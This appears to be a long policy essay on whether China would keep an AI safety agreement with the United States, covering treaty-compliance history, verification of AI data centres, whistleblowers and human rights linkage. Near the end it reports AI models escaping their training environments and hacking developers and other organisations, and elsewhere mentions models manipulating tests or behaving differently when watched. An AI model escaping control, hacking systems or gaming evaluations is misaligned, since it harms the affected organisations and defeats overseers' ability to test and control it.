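That conclusion is disputed. An earlier study by Beth Simmons estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, and von Stein reduced the figure to 13. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that selection explained only a little of the difference. When they removed von Stein's correction for hidden motives and kept the rest of her method, the estimate rose from about 13 points to only 16. Most of the difference came from other statistical choices, especially how she allowed for the time since a country's last restriction.

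Simmons and Hopkins also argue that a treaty can attract governments that expect to comply, and can give them a reason to keep complying when they are later tempted to break it, because doing so would damage their reputation. Some may even change their behaviour in preparation for signing.

A rule about currency payments has little to do with AI, but the same problem would arise if China promised to keep its own models under control. China already has reason to do that, so Americans would learn little from its compliance about what it would do if a dangerous model could give it an advantage.

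### What the Soviet Union kept and broke

Each side usually has something to lose by breaking a security agreement, because if one builds forbidden missiles, the other can too. The Soviet Union imprisoned its critics for most of its existence and signed several such agreements, so its record is a useful test.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention bans countries from making or stockpiling germs for use as weapons, but it provides for no inspectors. Moscow then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of the work in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the plant but could not prove it. The best evidence came in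 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the programme in 1992.

The threat of retaliation did little here. Western governments did not know enough to act, and the United States, which had given up its biological weapons in 1969, did not want them back. Some of the Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. A government that cannot check on its rival may break a promise because it expects the rival to do the same.

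The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, also from 1972, limited defences against nuclear missiles. Each side could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory and facing outwards, because a radar deep inland might help guide such defences. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft, but the United States called it a violation and refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range missiles while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to take it down, and its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar had violated the treaty.

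The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went better. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each country watched the other cut up or blow up its missiles, visited its bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside one of its missile plants.

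By then Mikhail Gorbachev was releasing political prisoners, but his government's more liberal character cannot explain why it kept the missile treaty while breaking another agreement. Biopreparat continued its work throughout the years when Soviet crews were destroying missiles in front of American inspectors. Inspection probably explains much of the difference. Moscow also had a strong interest in the missile treaty, since American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

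The treaty's inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

### The banned gas from eastern China

Three Chinese cases are more similar to AI risk because each involved a danger or a loss that crossed borders. The best measured case involves CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol required China and the other parties to stop producing it by 2010.

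By 2013 the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than before, although it should have been falling faster. Scientists announced in 2018 that somebody was probably making the gas again. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reported that monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded spikes whenever polluted air blew over from eastern China, while stations elsewhere had recorded no such rise. Researchers used wind patterns to trace the increase mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

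A fact sheet from the US government's atmospheric agency, NOAA (2021), gives the estimates, shown here in tonnes a year.

| Period | Eastern China | World |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 7,200 | 56,000 |
| 2014–2017 | 15,000 | 70,000 |
| 2019 | 5,000 | 52,000 |

The figures are uncertain. The peak for eastern China, for instance, could be 4,000 tonnes too high or too low. But two related chemicals rose and fell similarly, which suggests that factories were producing CFC-11 and that the gas was not just leaking from old refrigerators and foam. According to NOAA, eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the worldwide fall by 2019. Nobody has identified where the rest of the extra gas came from, because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations.

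Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had separately reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* says the authorities found and closed some illegal plants. There is no sign that Beijing ordered the production or gained from it. It failed to enforce its promise on its own companies, and the same could happen with an AI developer.

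This is the most encouraging of the Chinese cases. Outsiders detected the violation without entering the country, and emissions fell within about a year of the announcement. But the choice was easy for Beijing, because it gave up little by closing some foam suppliers and could blame criminals for the embarrassment.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama each promised that their government would not carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. The promises did not cover ordinary spying. The previous year American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking US companies, and in the weeks before Xi's visit the US government indicated that it was preparing sanctions.

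The hacking declined for a while. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by 72 groups it linked to China had fallen sharply. However, the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Von Stein found the same pattern at the IMF. The decline may have happened because the criminal charges worried Beijing, or because Xi's reorganisation of the army disrupted the hackers or ended their paid side work. The promise may have helped too, but its effect is hard to separate from the other possible causes.

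In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The United States and Britain accused China of breaking its promise, which Beijing denied. Hackers reuse software and servers, so investigators can often trace such attacks, but they seldom publish all their evidence. The promise's wording also left room for argument, because it allowed theft that helped an air force but not theft that helped an aircraft maker, and a stolen jet engine design could help either.

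By 2018 the threat behind Beijing's promise was also much weaker. The United States had already put tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over stolen technology, so Beijing had less chance of avoiding penalties by keeping its word.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

The third case most resembles the incident channel that China and the United States agreed to set up for AI. China hid the SARS epidemic for months in 2002 and 2003, and governments then strengthened the International Health Regulations. These legally binding rules require a country to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency, and to keep sharing what it knows.

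On 31 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission published a notice about patients with an unexplained pneumonia. WHO learned of it from that notice and from online reports, and asked Beijing for information the next day. Chinese officials sent details of 44 cases on 3 January. The same day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease and later died of it.

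More serious delays followed. Chinese laboratories had worked out the virus's genetic sequence in the first days of January, but no one published it until 11 January, when a Shanghai team released it through an Australian colleague. The authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day for "rectification". According to documents obtained by the Associated Press, the head of the national health commission privately told provincial officials on 14 January that the situation was grave. The government did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people.

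Beijing says it acted openly and quickly. It did tell the world far sooner than it had with SARS, and doctors could not be sure of much about a new disease in the first week. The system that governments built after SARS may deserve some credit. Still, delays of a week or two mattered a great deal because the epidemic was doubling every few days, and national officials were responsible for some of them.

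China faced no formal penalty, because the regulations contain none. When Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, China soon put heavy tariffs on Australian barley, officially over unfair pricing. Countries that report promptly can suffer too. South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many governments banned flights from southern Africa. Any government deciding whether to report an AI accident would notice both examples.

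### What made the difference?

The six cases differ in what the government stood to gain by cheating, in how outsiders found out, and in what happened next.

| Promise | What cheating offered | How outsiders found out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biological weapons (Soviet Union) | A secret weapon | A defector, after many years | Broken for about two decades |
| No inland warning radars (Soviet Union) | A cheaper or better radar | Satellites | Broken, then put right after six years |
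| Destroy medium-range missiles (Soviet Union) | A few hidden missiles | Inspectors would probably have seen it | Kept |
| No CFC-11 production (China) | Profit for some companies, nothing for Beijing | Air samples abroad | Broken, then mostly put right |
| No commercial hacking (China) | Valuable technology | Traces in victims' computers | Less hacking at first, later broken according to Washington |
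| Report outbreaks quickly (China) | A short delay in bad news | Doctors, leaks and sick travellers | Partly kept, with harmful delays |

Detecting a violation did not always end it. The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk stood for six years after satellites found it, and Moscow gave it up when it wanted a missile treaty that Washington would not conclude while the radar remained. The CFC-11 violations ended sooner after detection because Beijing had little reason to protect the violators.

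A shared interest in containing a threat was not enough to ensure disclosure either. In January 2020, China had as much to lose from COVID-19 as any country, yet its officials held back information. The epidemic's full harm was uncertain and weeks away, while an official who reported bad news could expect trouble the same day. Anyone in China who had to report an escaped AI model would face much the same choice.

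By this measure, a promise to keep dangerous models out of terrorists' hands looks more like the CFC-11 case, at least as long as the violator is a company that Beijing does not want to protect. A promise not to build a more powerful model in secret looks more like the biological weapons case, because cheating would bring a large advantage and a rival might learn of it only from a defector.

### How much weight can six cases bear?

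These cases are well known because something went wrong or the negotiators achieved something unusual. Other violations may never have been discovered, so the record may make repressive governments look more compliant than they are. But agreements that work also attract little attention. For example, China has accepted international inspectors at chemical plants since the 1990s and has announced no nuclear test since 1996, though the US government has questioned whether it has stopped testing entirely.

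Starting with Iraq and North Korea instead would lead to a more pessimistic conclusion, particularly about inspections that cover only what a government chooses to declare. Saddam Hussein's Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while international inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and North Korea also cheated on its nuclear promises.

The cases include no democracies, so they cannot show whether repressive governments break security agreements more often than others do. They also cannot be used to estimate the percentages in the earlier example of 200 governments, which would require counting many agreements across many kinds of government. Hathaway made such a comparison for human rights treaties, with mixed results. Full democracies that ratified the genocide convention had better records than she would otherwise have expected, but those that ratified the torture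 convention had worse ones.

The Soviet comparison is the strongest evidence here because it shows how the same government treated different agreements. It is good evidence that a repressive state can keep a security agreement, at least when the agreement suits it and compliance is closely inspected, but much weaker evidence of how often such states do so, or of how China would act. China's economy depends far more on trade with its rivals than the Soviet economy did.

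## Could outsiders check whether China was keeping an AI agreement?

Outsiders could probably tell whether China was building very large AI data centres. They would find it much harder to learn what the computers inside were doing, unless Beijing admitted inspectors or somebody who worked there talked. Even if China was keeping its word, repression would make it harder to convince its rivals, because Beijing frightens or imprisons many of the people those rivals would be most likely to believe.

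Outsiders have little to check so far, because the September 2026 agreement sets no limits. A week after Xi's visit, Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But reliable checks could take years to prepare, and IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to start preparing them.

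### Who would speak up?

Violations are often discovered because an employee tells a journalist, a researcher notices something odd or a lawsuit forces a company to hand over its files. All three are less likely in China. The Committee to Protect Journalists counted 50 journalists in Chinese prisons in December 2024, more than in any other country. In 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for its clients, and detained five Chinese employees. Chinese courts published less than a third as many judgments online in 2023 as in 2020, so a dismissed engineer's lawsuit might never become public.

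The law on state secrets is a more direct threat to whistleblowers. It covers science, technology and economic development as well as defence. A 2024 revision also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. Giving state secrets or intelligence to foreigners usually carries five to ten years in prison, or up to life in the worst cases. Officials decide what is secret, so an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a failed safety test might not know beforehand whether that was a crime.

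In the human rights plan for 2026–2030, the State Council Information Office promises a system to keep whistleblowers safe and their identities confidential, but adds that the authorities will punish "malicious reporting and false accusations". Most countries punish people who knowingly make false accusations, but "malicious" describes a motive, so officials could use the word against someone whose report was true. The promise also seems meant for people who report wrongdoing to the Chinese authorities, and it cannot override the state secrets law for someone who talks to foreigners.

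Secret information has leaked even from Xinjiang, but the China Cables took about two years to become public. A similar delay could make a report about a dangerous AI model useless.

### Checking the machines

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent "layers" of verification, three using equipment and three using people. It covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish that each model was made as its developer says, that its test results are genuine, that known data centres did no unreported work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

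Verification usually starts with a declaration in which each government lists its large data centres and their uses. China could do this without becoming a more open society, but outsiders would have little reason to believe an unchecked list. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that developers' self-reporting does not replace external oversight. A declaration is still useful because it gives inspectors specific claims to test, and a false one would itself break the agreement.

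Security features built into chips could provide some of the evidence by recording what the chips had done, and cryptography could keep the details private. As Lawfare explains, one country can run an agreed program on its secret data and show the other only the result, along with proof that it ran the right program on the right data. China might, for example, prove that a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing the model.

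This method does not need anyone to speak freely, but both governments would have to trust the chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned the American chip maker Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip it sold to China, after American legislators proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Washington would be at least as suspicious of chips from Huawei. Baker and colleagues also warn that the technical problems remain unsolved and that countries might have to replace insecure chips.

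Two other layers avoid some of this distrust by attaching separate devices, which both sides have examined, to existing machines. Some devices would read the data passing between chips, and others would measure things like power use to estimate how much computing had taken place. Precise results might require millions of devices, one for every chip. Governments could install far fewer if they accepted a larger margin of error.

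### Visits and satellites

Inspectors need access more than they need an open society, as the Soviet missile inspections showed. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests China's civil nuclear industry as a precedent, because the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects sites there alongside Chinese regulators who answer to the Party. The precedent is limited because China accepts these inspections voluntarily and chooses which facilities are eligible. An AI agreement would also need to give inspectors some right to visit sites that China had not declared.

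The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, though no member has ever done so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites this as a precedent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge the host country had agreed to. It is hard to imagine Beijing or Washington accepting foreign searches of its best laboratories at present, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concedes that disputes over law, commerce and sovereignty may stop verification before technical limits do.

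Governments can photograph China by satellite without its permission. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they could use satellites within a year to look for new data centres, chip factories and power infrastructure. Infrared images might also show which data centres are running, because constant computing and cooling keep a building at a fairly steady temperature. But satellite images probably cannot distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one, let alone show what a model can do.

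Energy data have a similar weakness. A large new power supply may help analysts decide where to look, but many industries use a lot of electricity. In an open country, analysts could then read planning applications and court filings or call a local reporter. In China, they would have fewer such sources and less reason to trust official electricity figures.

### Asking the people who work there

Baker and colleagues expect methods that rely on people to be ready soonest, because they need little new technology. Large AI projects involve many possible witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. The number of witnesses may fall as AI does more of the work, though people would still build data centres and give the orders.

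To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues propose that a company regularly send its relevant staff to an office the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported a problem. Inspectors could also interview staff using an agreed list of questions and look for inconsistent answers.

Such a scheme would make informing safer in any country, but it would offer the least protection in China. An engineer would have to trust the secrecy completely, because being found out could mean prison as well as dismissal. Staff would also know that police can trace their movements, phones and contacts after they leave the building. The draft treaty's commentary discusses protecting whistleblowers as refugees, but notes that this may require a further agreement between countries. Asylum would also help only people who could leave China,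 and in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

Researchers disagree about whether to develop better lie detectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists them as a possible measure. Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because they could be abused, and this seems the wiser view. Chinese companies already advertise cameras that supposedly read a suspect's motives, and police would surely want reliable lie detectors.

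The sixth layer is national intelligence, which includes spying, hacking and intercepted messages. It does not need Beijing's consent, but repression makes spies harder to recruit. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. Other countries also find intelligence less convincing than an inspector's report, because governments rarely publish all their evidence and are sometimes wrong, as the United States was about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

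| Method | Does it need Beijing's cooperation? | Does it depend on an open society? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Yes | Not to make the list, but outsiders need other evidence to believe it |
| Features built into chips | Yes | Very little |
| Separate sensors and network devices | Yes | Very little, though staff could expose tampering |
| Inspections | Yes | Partly, because inspectors learn more if staff can talk |
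| Satellites and energy data | No for satellites, partly for energy | Only for working out what a site is |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Mostly | Heavily |
| National intelligence | No | Partly, because fear deters sources |

### How much does fear weaken the checks?

Suppose each of the six layers has a 30% chance of exposing a particular violation, and the layers fail independently. The chance that all six miss it is 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one exposes it is about 88%. If fear cuts the chance to 5% each for whistleblowers and interviews, the overall chance of detection falls only to about 78%.

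However, the three technical layers are not ready. With only whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, the chance of detection is 66% in an open society, but 37% where fear has the same effect. Repression therefore does the most damage now, while verification still depends on people. The percentages are invented, and the first pair probably understates the damage, because frightened staff would also be less likely to report tampering with the equipment.

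How soon better equipment arrives depends largely on whether governments pay for it. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Some Chinese researchers want to make that effort. Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that countries should build means of verification before they trust one another. Dong wants independent tests that others can repeat, but warns that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and foreign researchers, also calls for more research and testing.

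### Could a surveillance state enforce the rules better?

The opposite argument is that China's control over its companies would help it keep an agreement. To honour a limit on dangerous models, a government needs to know who is building them, and the Chinese authorities already learn a good deal about this through registration and filing rules. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites research that contrasts this licensing approach with America's preference for prohibiting particular uses. If Beijing decided to stop a training run, no Chinese company could delay the decision for months in court.

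In 2021 the Chinese authorities ordered Bitcoin miners, who use warehouses full of specialised computers, to shut down. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from a little under half that spring to almost nothing in July. By September it was back above a fifth, so many miners had apparently carried on or started again. A large AI cluster should be easier to find than scattered miners, but even a government that watches its people as closely as China's does can miss a lot of computing.

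The Cambridge researchers could make their estimate because mining companies shared data on where their members' computers seemed to be. AI training leaves no comparable public record. China's filing system covers services for the public, so it would not cover a company's most dangerous model if the company used it only internally. Even if the authorities know about such a model, they don't have to tell foreigners.

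Surveillance would therefore help Beijing enforce a rule without giving outsiders much evidence that it had done so. It would not help if the state itself were running the forbidden project, and it might even make matters worse, because police could use it to find an engineer who reported the violation.

Beijing could use some of this capacity to help outsiders check its compliance, if it wanted to. It could give inspectors its confidential records on large models and let them compare a random sample with what they found at data centres. Because supervision is close, outsiders who found a large secret project could also more reasonably assume that Beijing had known about it.

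### Can an agreement work without trust?

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that outsiders could check China's compliance, though she accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Wagman, a Harvard fellow and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants cheating to be so easy to detect, and its consequences so severe, that keeping the agreement becomes the rational choice. Under her proposal, the United States and China would agree on early warning signs and on which work to slow or pause when those signs appeared.

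Suppose a government gains 10 points by cheating and loses 20 if it is caught. It then benefits from cheating whenever the chance of detection is below 50%. At the 37% in the earlier example, the expected penalty is 7.4 points, so a government that cared only about points would cheat. At 66%, the expected penalty is about 13 points, and it would comply. Wagman's argument is sound, but it replaces the need for trust with a need for detection, and repression makes cheating harder to detect.

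Satellites might detect one of her warning signs, an unusual increase in computing power, if it required new buildings. The others include AI doing much more of the research on AI, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, and developers becoming unable to tell what their systems are doing. Outsiders would seldom see these without access to the laboratory or its staff.

Wagman also assumes that the two governments can agree on which dangers matter, and some evidence supports this. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and American policy has changed a good deal since.

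Punishing a violation may be harder than detecting one. *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't cover what should happen after detection. Washington's obvious threat is to restrict China's access to advanced chips, but it already does that, and a penalty deters only if China can avoid it by complying. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that chip controls were not part of the talks in September. Beijing therefore has little reason to think that keeping an AI agreement would win it better access to chips, or that it would lose much more by breaking one than it is already losing.

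## Should human rights be part of agreements on catastrophic AI risk?

The September 2026 agreement between China and the United States does not mention human rights. Adding them to a later agreement might protect some of the people Chinese police watch, but it might also give either government an excuse to walk away. In the Cold War, rights demands worked best when Moscow wanted something specific in return, and arms talks continued alongside them. That history gives little support for refusing to discuss a shared danger until the other side reforms.

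### The dispute over Bletchley Park

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited China to the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. In a letter quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she wrote that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and had used technology to oppress millions. She added that no reasonable person would expect China to keep a promise made at the summit, given its attitude to international law.

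Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom China had sanctioned for criticising its conduct in Xinjiang, thought that engaging with Beijing made Britain look weak. The timing was also awkward because British police had recently arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, The Independent reported. But *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) quotes Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who wanted a tougher China policy and feared that rulers would use AI to detect dissent before it happened. He still called Sunak's invitation "broadly good news" because he did not want to shut China out before the conversation had started.

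Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, argued that no serious AI strategy could omit at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, but he did not defend China's record. His representative on AI, Matt Clifford, wrote that the discussion had to include countries with which Britain had "profound differences", according to PoliticsHome. The government planned to admit Chinese officials on the summit's first day and keep the second for like-minded countries. Only like-minded governments joined the agreement with AI companies on testing models before release.

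China attended the summit and signed its declaration. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said this proved wrong both those who would have excluded China and those who thought it would never agree to anything. It did refute the second group, but Truss had predicted that China would not keep its word, and signing could not show whether she was right. The declaration listed shared concerns and imposed hardly any duties, so Beijing had few commitments to break. It also mentioned human rights and called for "human-centric" AI, which suggests that Beijing will accept such language when it creates no obligations.

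### The case for leaving rights out

Someone can think the camps in Xinjiang were a crime and still want to leave them out of an AI safety agreement, since a man-made pandemic would kill Uyghurs too. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but he sees some chance of worldwide restraint on biological weapons because dictatorships do not want mass bioterrorism either.

The accidents of 2026 strengthen this case. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published just before Xi's state visit, recounts how OpenAI models broke out of their training environment in July and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month, and models from Google and China's Moonshot also went beyond what their testers had intended. Developers working under very different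 governments had much the same problem.

In the article, Dylan Welch expected little from the summit because the two countries have different priorities, politics and business models. Welch still wanted the countries to build communication channels before they needed them. They have so little common ground that negotiators could easily lose it by raising Xinjiang, which Beijing regards as an internal matter.

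A combined agreement would also be more fragile once signed. If Chinese police arrested a group of Tibetan monks, Washington might feel obliged to suspend the whole agreement, including the exchange of warnings about escaped models. Beijing could do the same over American immigration raids.

One objection to leaving human rights out of these agreements is that the people harmed by the omission are not represented at the talks. Xi gains prestige from agreements with Washington, while Uyghurs get nothing in return. Some safety research could even make their situation worse, because a method for making AI reliably obey its operators would also suit a police force that wants software that never refuses an order. This is a good reason to be careful about joint research on controlling AI, but a much weaker objection to a hotline, since telling Beijing that a model has escaped does not help its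 police watch anyone.

### What Sakharov wanted

The best-known advocate of linking peace to human rights was Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident. His Nobel lecture, *Peace, Progress, Human Rights* (Sakharov, 1975), called disarmament and international security "inconceivable without an open society", in which people can publish, travel and find out what their government is doing. In a 1974 letter to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and President Richard Nixon, he warned that avoiding humanitarian problems would doom their cooperation to "sterility" (A Chronicle of Current Events, *Letters and Statements, July 1974*, 1974).

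His reasons were practical as well as moral. Inspectors need openness to do their work, and citizens cannot oppose a decision they know nothing about. Sakharov (1983), in *The Danger of Thermonuclear War*, pointed out that Soviet citizens did not know who had decided to invade Afghanistan, or how. Chinese citizens would be no more able to learn who had approved a secret and dangerous AI project. Sakharov also feared that closer relations would let totalitarian states rely on Western science without reforming. American supporters of chip controls now make the same argument about China.

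But Sakharov did not want arms talks to wait until the Soviet Union became free. In the 1983 article, written in internal exile, he gave nuclear disarmament talks the highest priority and wanted them to continue even when relations were strained. In another essay, reproduced on Sakharov.space, he put preventing nuclear war ahead of every other issue, while counting civil rights as part of the solution. In *Of Arms and Reforms*, he also opposed Moscow's insistence on tying cuts in nuclear weapons to a deal on missile defence. That dispute was not about rights, but it shows that he disliked letting one disagreement block progress on another. People who cite him as a reason not to negotiate with China leave out his support for arms talks with a Soviet Union that was not yet free.

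Better compliance can still justify some demands that make Beijing less likely to sign. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Beijing would sign a narrow agreement and a 40% chance that it would then keep it. The chance that it would do both is 20%. If a demand for more openness cut the chance of signing to 30% but raised the chance of compliance to 70%, the chance of both would be 21%, about the same. If the demand did not affect compliance, the chance of both would be only 12%.

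These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the difference between two kinds of demand. Protecting engineers who talk to inspectors would make cheating harder, so it might be worth some risk to the deal. Negotiators who want Uyghur-language schools restored need a different argument, and probably a different source of pressure, because even if the demand is just, meeting it would not make cheating harder.

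### Trade in return for emigration

The United States tried linkage in the 1970s. In 1972 the Soviet government imposed a very high exit tax on educated Jews who wanted to emigrate. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with a trade bill amendment denying the Soviet Union normal tariffs and American credit unless it let people leave. According to Freedman's *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, the Soviet government began to make concessions, first offering exemptions from the tax and then setting it aside.

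In October 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger reached an informal understanding with Jackson on emigration, but Moscow rejected its terms in January 1975, as the State Department's official history records. By then, Freedman explains, Congress had passed a separate amendment limiting American credit to $300 million over four years, when Soviet leaders had hoped for as much as $40 billion. A hundred Soviet Jews signed a letter blaming this limit, rather than Jackson's amendment, for the collapse of the deal, according to JTA's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S. Not Due to Jackson Amendment in Trade Law*. They had reason to defend Jackson, their ally, but their explanation is plausible because Moscow had already been making concessions on emigration.

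The figures below come from Freedman for 1990 and, for the other years, from *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*, which the news agency JTA published in 1987.

| Year | Jews leaving the Soviet Union | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Almost 35,000 | Relations were good, and Congress was debating the amendment |
| 1975 | 13,221 | The amendment was law, and Moscow had rejected the trade deal |
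| 1979 | 51,320 | The two governments signed a missile treaty, SALT II |
| 1984 | 896 | Relations were very bad |
| 1990 | 213,042 | Mikhail Gorbachev was opening up the country and wanted Western help |

The same law was in force in the last four of these years while emigration varied more than two-hundredfold, so the law alone cannot explain the changes. In Freedman's reading, Moscow let more Jews leave whenever it wanted trade or other benefits from Washington, which would mean that linkage worked only while Moscow had something to gain. Critics of the amendment can point out that emigration was already high in 1972 and 1973, before it passed, though supporters can reply that Moscow knew it was coming.

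The Jackson-Vanik amendment tied trade to emigration but put no conditions on arms control, and the United States and the Soviet Union still signed SALT II. The Senate never ratified the treaty, but Sakharov blamed this mainly on the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A similar arrangement today would make tariffs or chip sales depend on China's treatment of Uyghurs, but would put no such condition on the AI incident channel.

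The United States has already tried tying human rights to another issue with China. In 1993 President Bill Clinton announced that he would renew normal tariffs on Chinese goods the following year only if China made progress on human rights. China conceded little, and American exporters lobbied hard against the threat. In May 1994 Clinton renewed the tariffs and dropped the condition. The threat failed largely because carrying it out would have hurt American companies too, and China's economy is far larger now.

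### A promise without a penalty

The Helsinki Final Act of August 1975 combined security, economic and humanitarian promises in one package. Thirty-five countries signed it, including the Soviet Union, which wanted the others to accept Europe's post-war borders. In exchange, Moscow promised to respect human rights and to make it easier for people and information to cross borders. The Act was not a treaty and set no penalties.

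At first the Helsinki Final Act did little for Soviet citizens. Sakharov saw no real improvement in the following months and thought hardliners were tightening their grip in some cases. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents set up the Moscow Helsinki Group to report violations, and the US Congress created a commission for the same purpose. Finch, in a University of Maryland thesis, calls them the two most important bodies monitoring Soviet compliance. The authorities sent Orlov to a labour camp, and by 1982 they had imprisoned or exiled so many members that the rest dissolved the group.

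The Helsinki Final Act had more effect in the long run. Dissidents in Poland and Czechoslovakia quoted it to their governments, and Western diplomats raised individual prisoners' cases at follow-up meetings throughout the 1980s. Some historians credit it with helping to end communist rule in Eastern Europe, although the region's economic decline and Gorbachev's refusal to send troops mattered at least as much.

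A Chinese version of the Helsinki Accords would probably achieve less, because the accords depended on people who could organise around the text. In 2008 Chinese dissidents published Charter 08, modelled on Czechoslovakia's Charter 77, which had cited Helsinki. Liu Xiaobo, one of its main authors, was sentenced to 11 years in prison and died in custody in 2017. Police can now find such a group much sooner by watching its members' phones and travel, so the surveillance that a rights clause was meant to restrain would also make it harder for people to organise around the clause.

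### Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

People who count AI-enabled repression among the catastrophic risks reject the idea that we have to choose between AI safety and human rights. Past dictatorships eventually fell or softened, but people under one that never did would lose their freedom for good.

The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of this argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. In *What the Future Holds*, Caplan quotes his own observation that totalitarian regimes have not lasted long. Hitler's survived less than 13 years, and both the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan sees succession as the weak point, because a new leader may not share the old one's convictions. Contact with freer countries makes this more likely, but a regime that avoids it will fall behind its rivals. He therefore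 fears any technology that solves the succession problem, and world government, which would remove the rivals.

Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand, though he admitted that this was guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower. Neither estimate covers the chance of a permanent dictatorship in China alone, which would not require anyone to conquer the world.

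In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explains how AI could make repression last. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. A government with powerful enough AI would need far fewer people. It could read everyone's communications and list those who disagreed with it, even if they never said so openly. It could also influence each citizen over many years through a personal AI companion, and use armed drones against those who still resisted.

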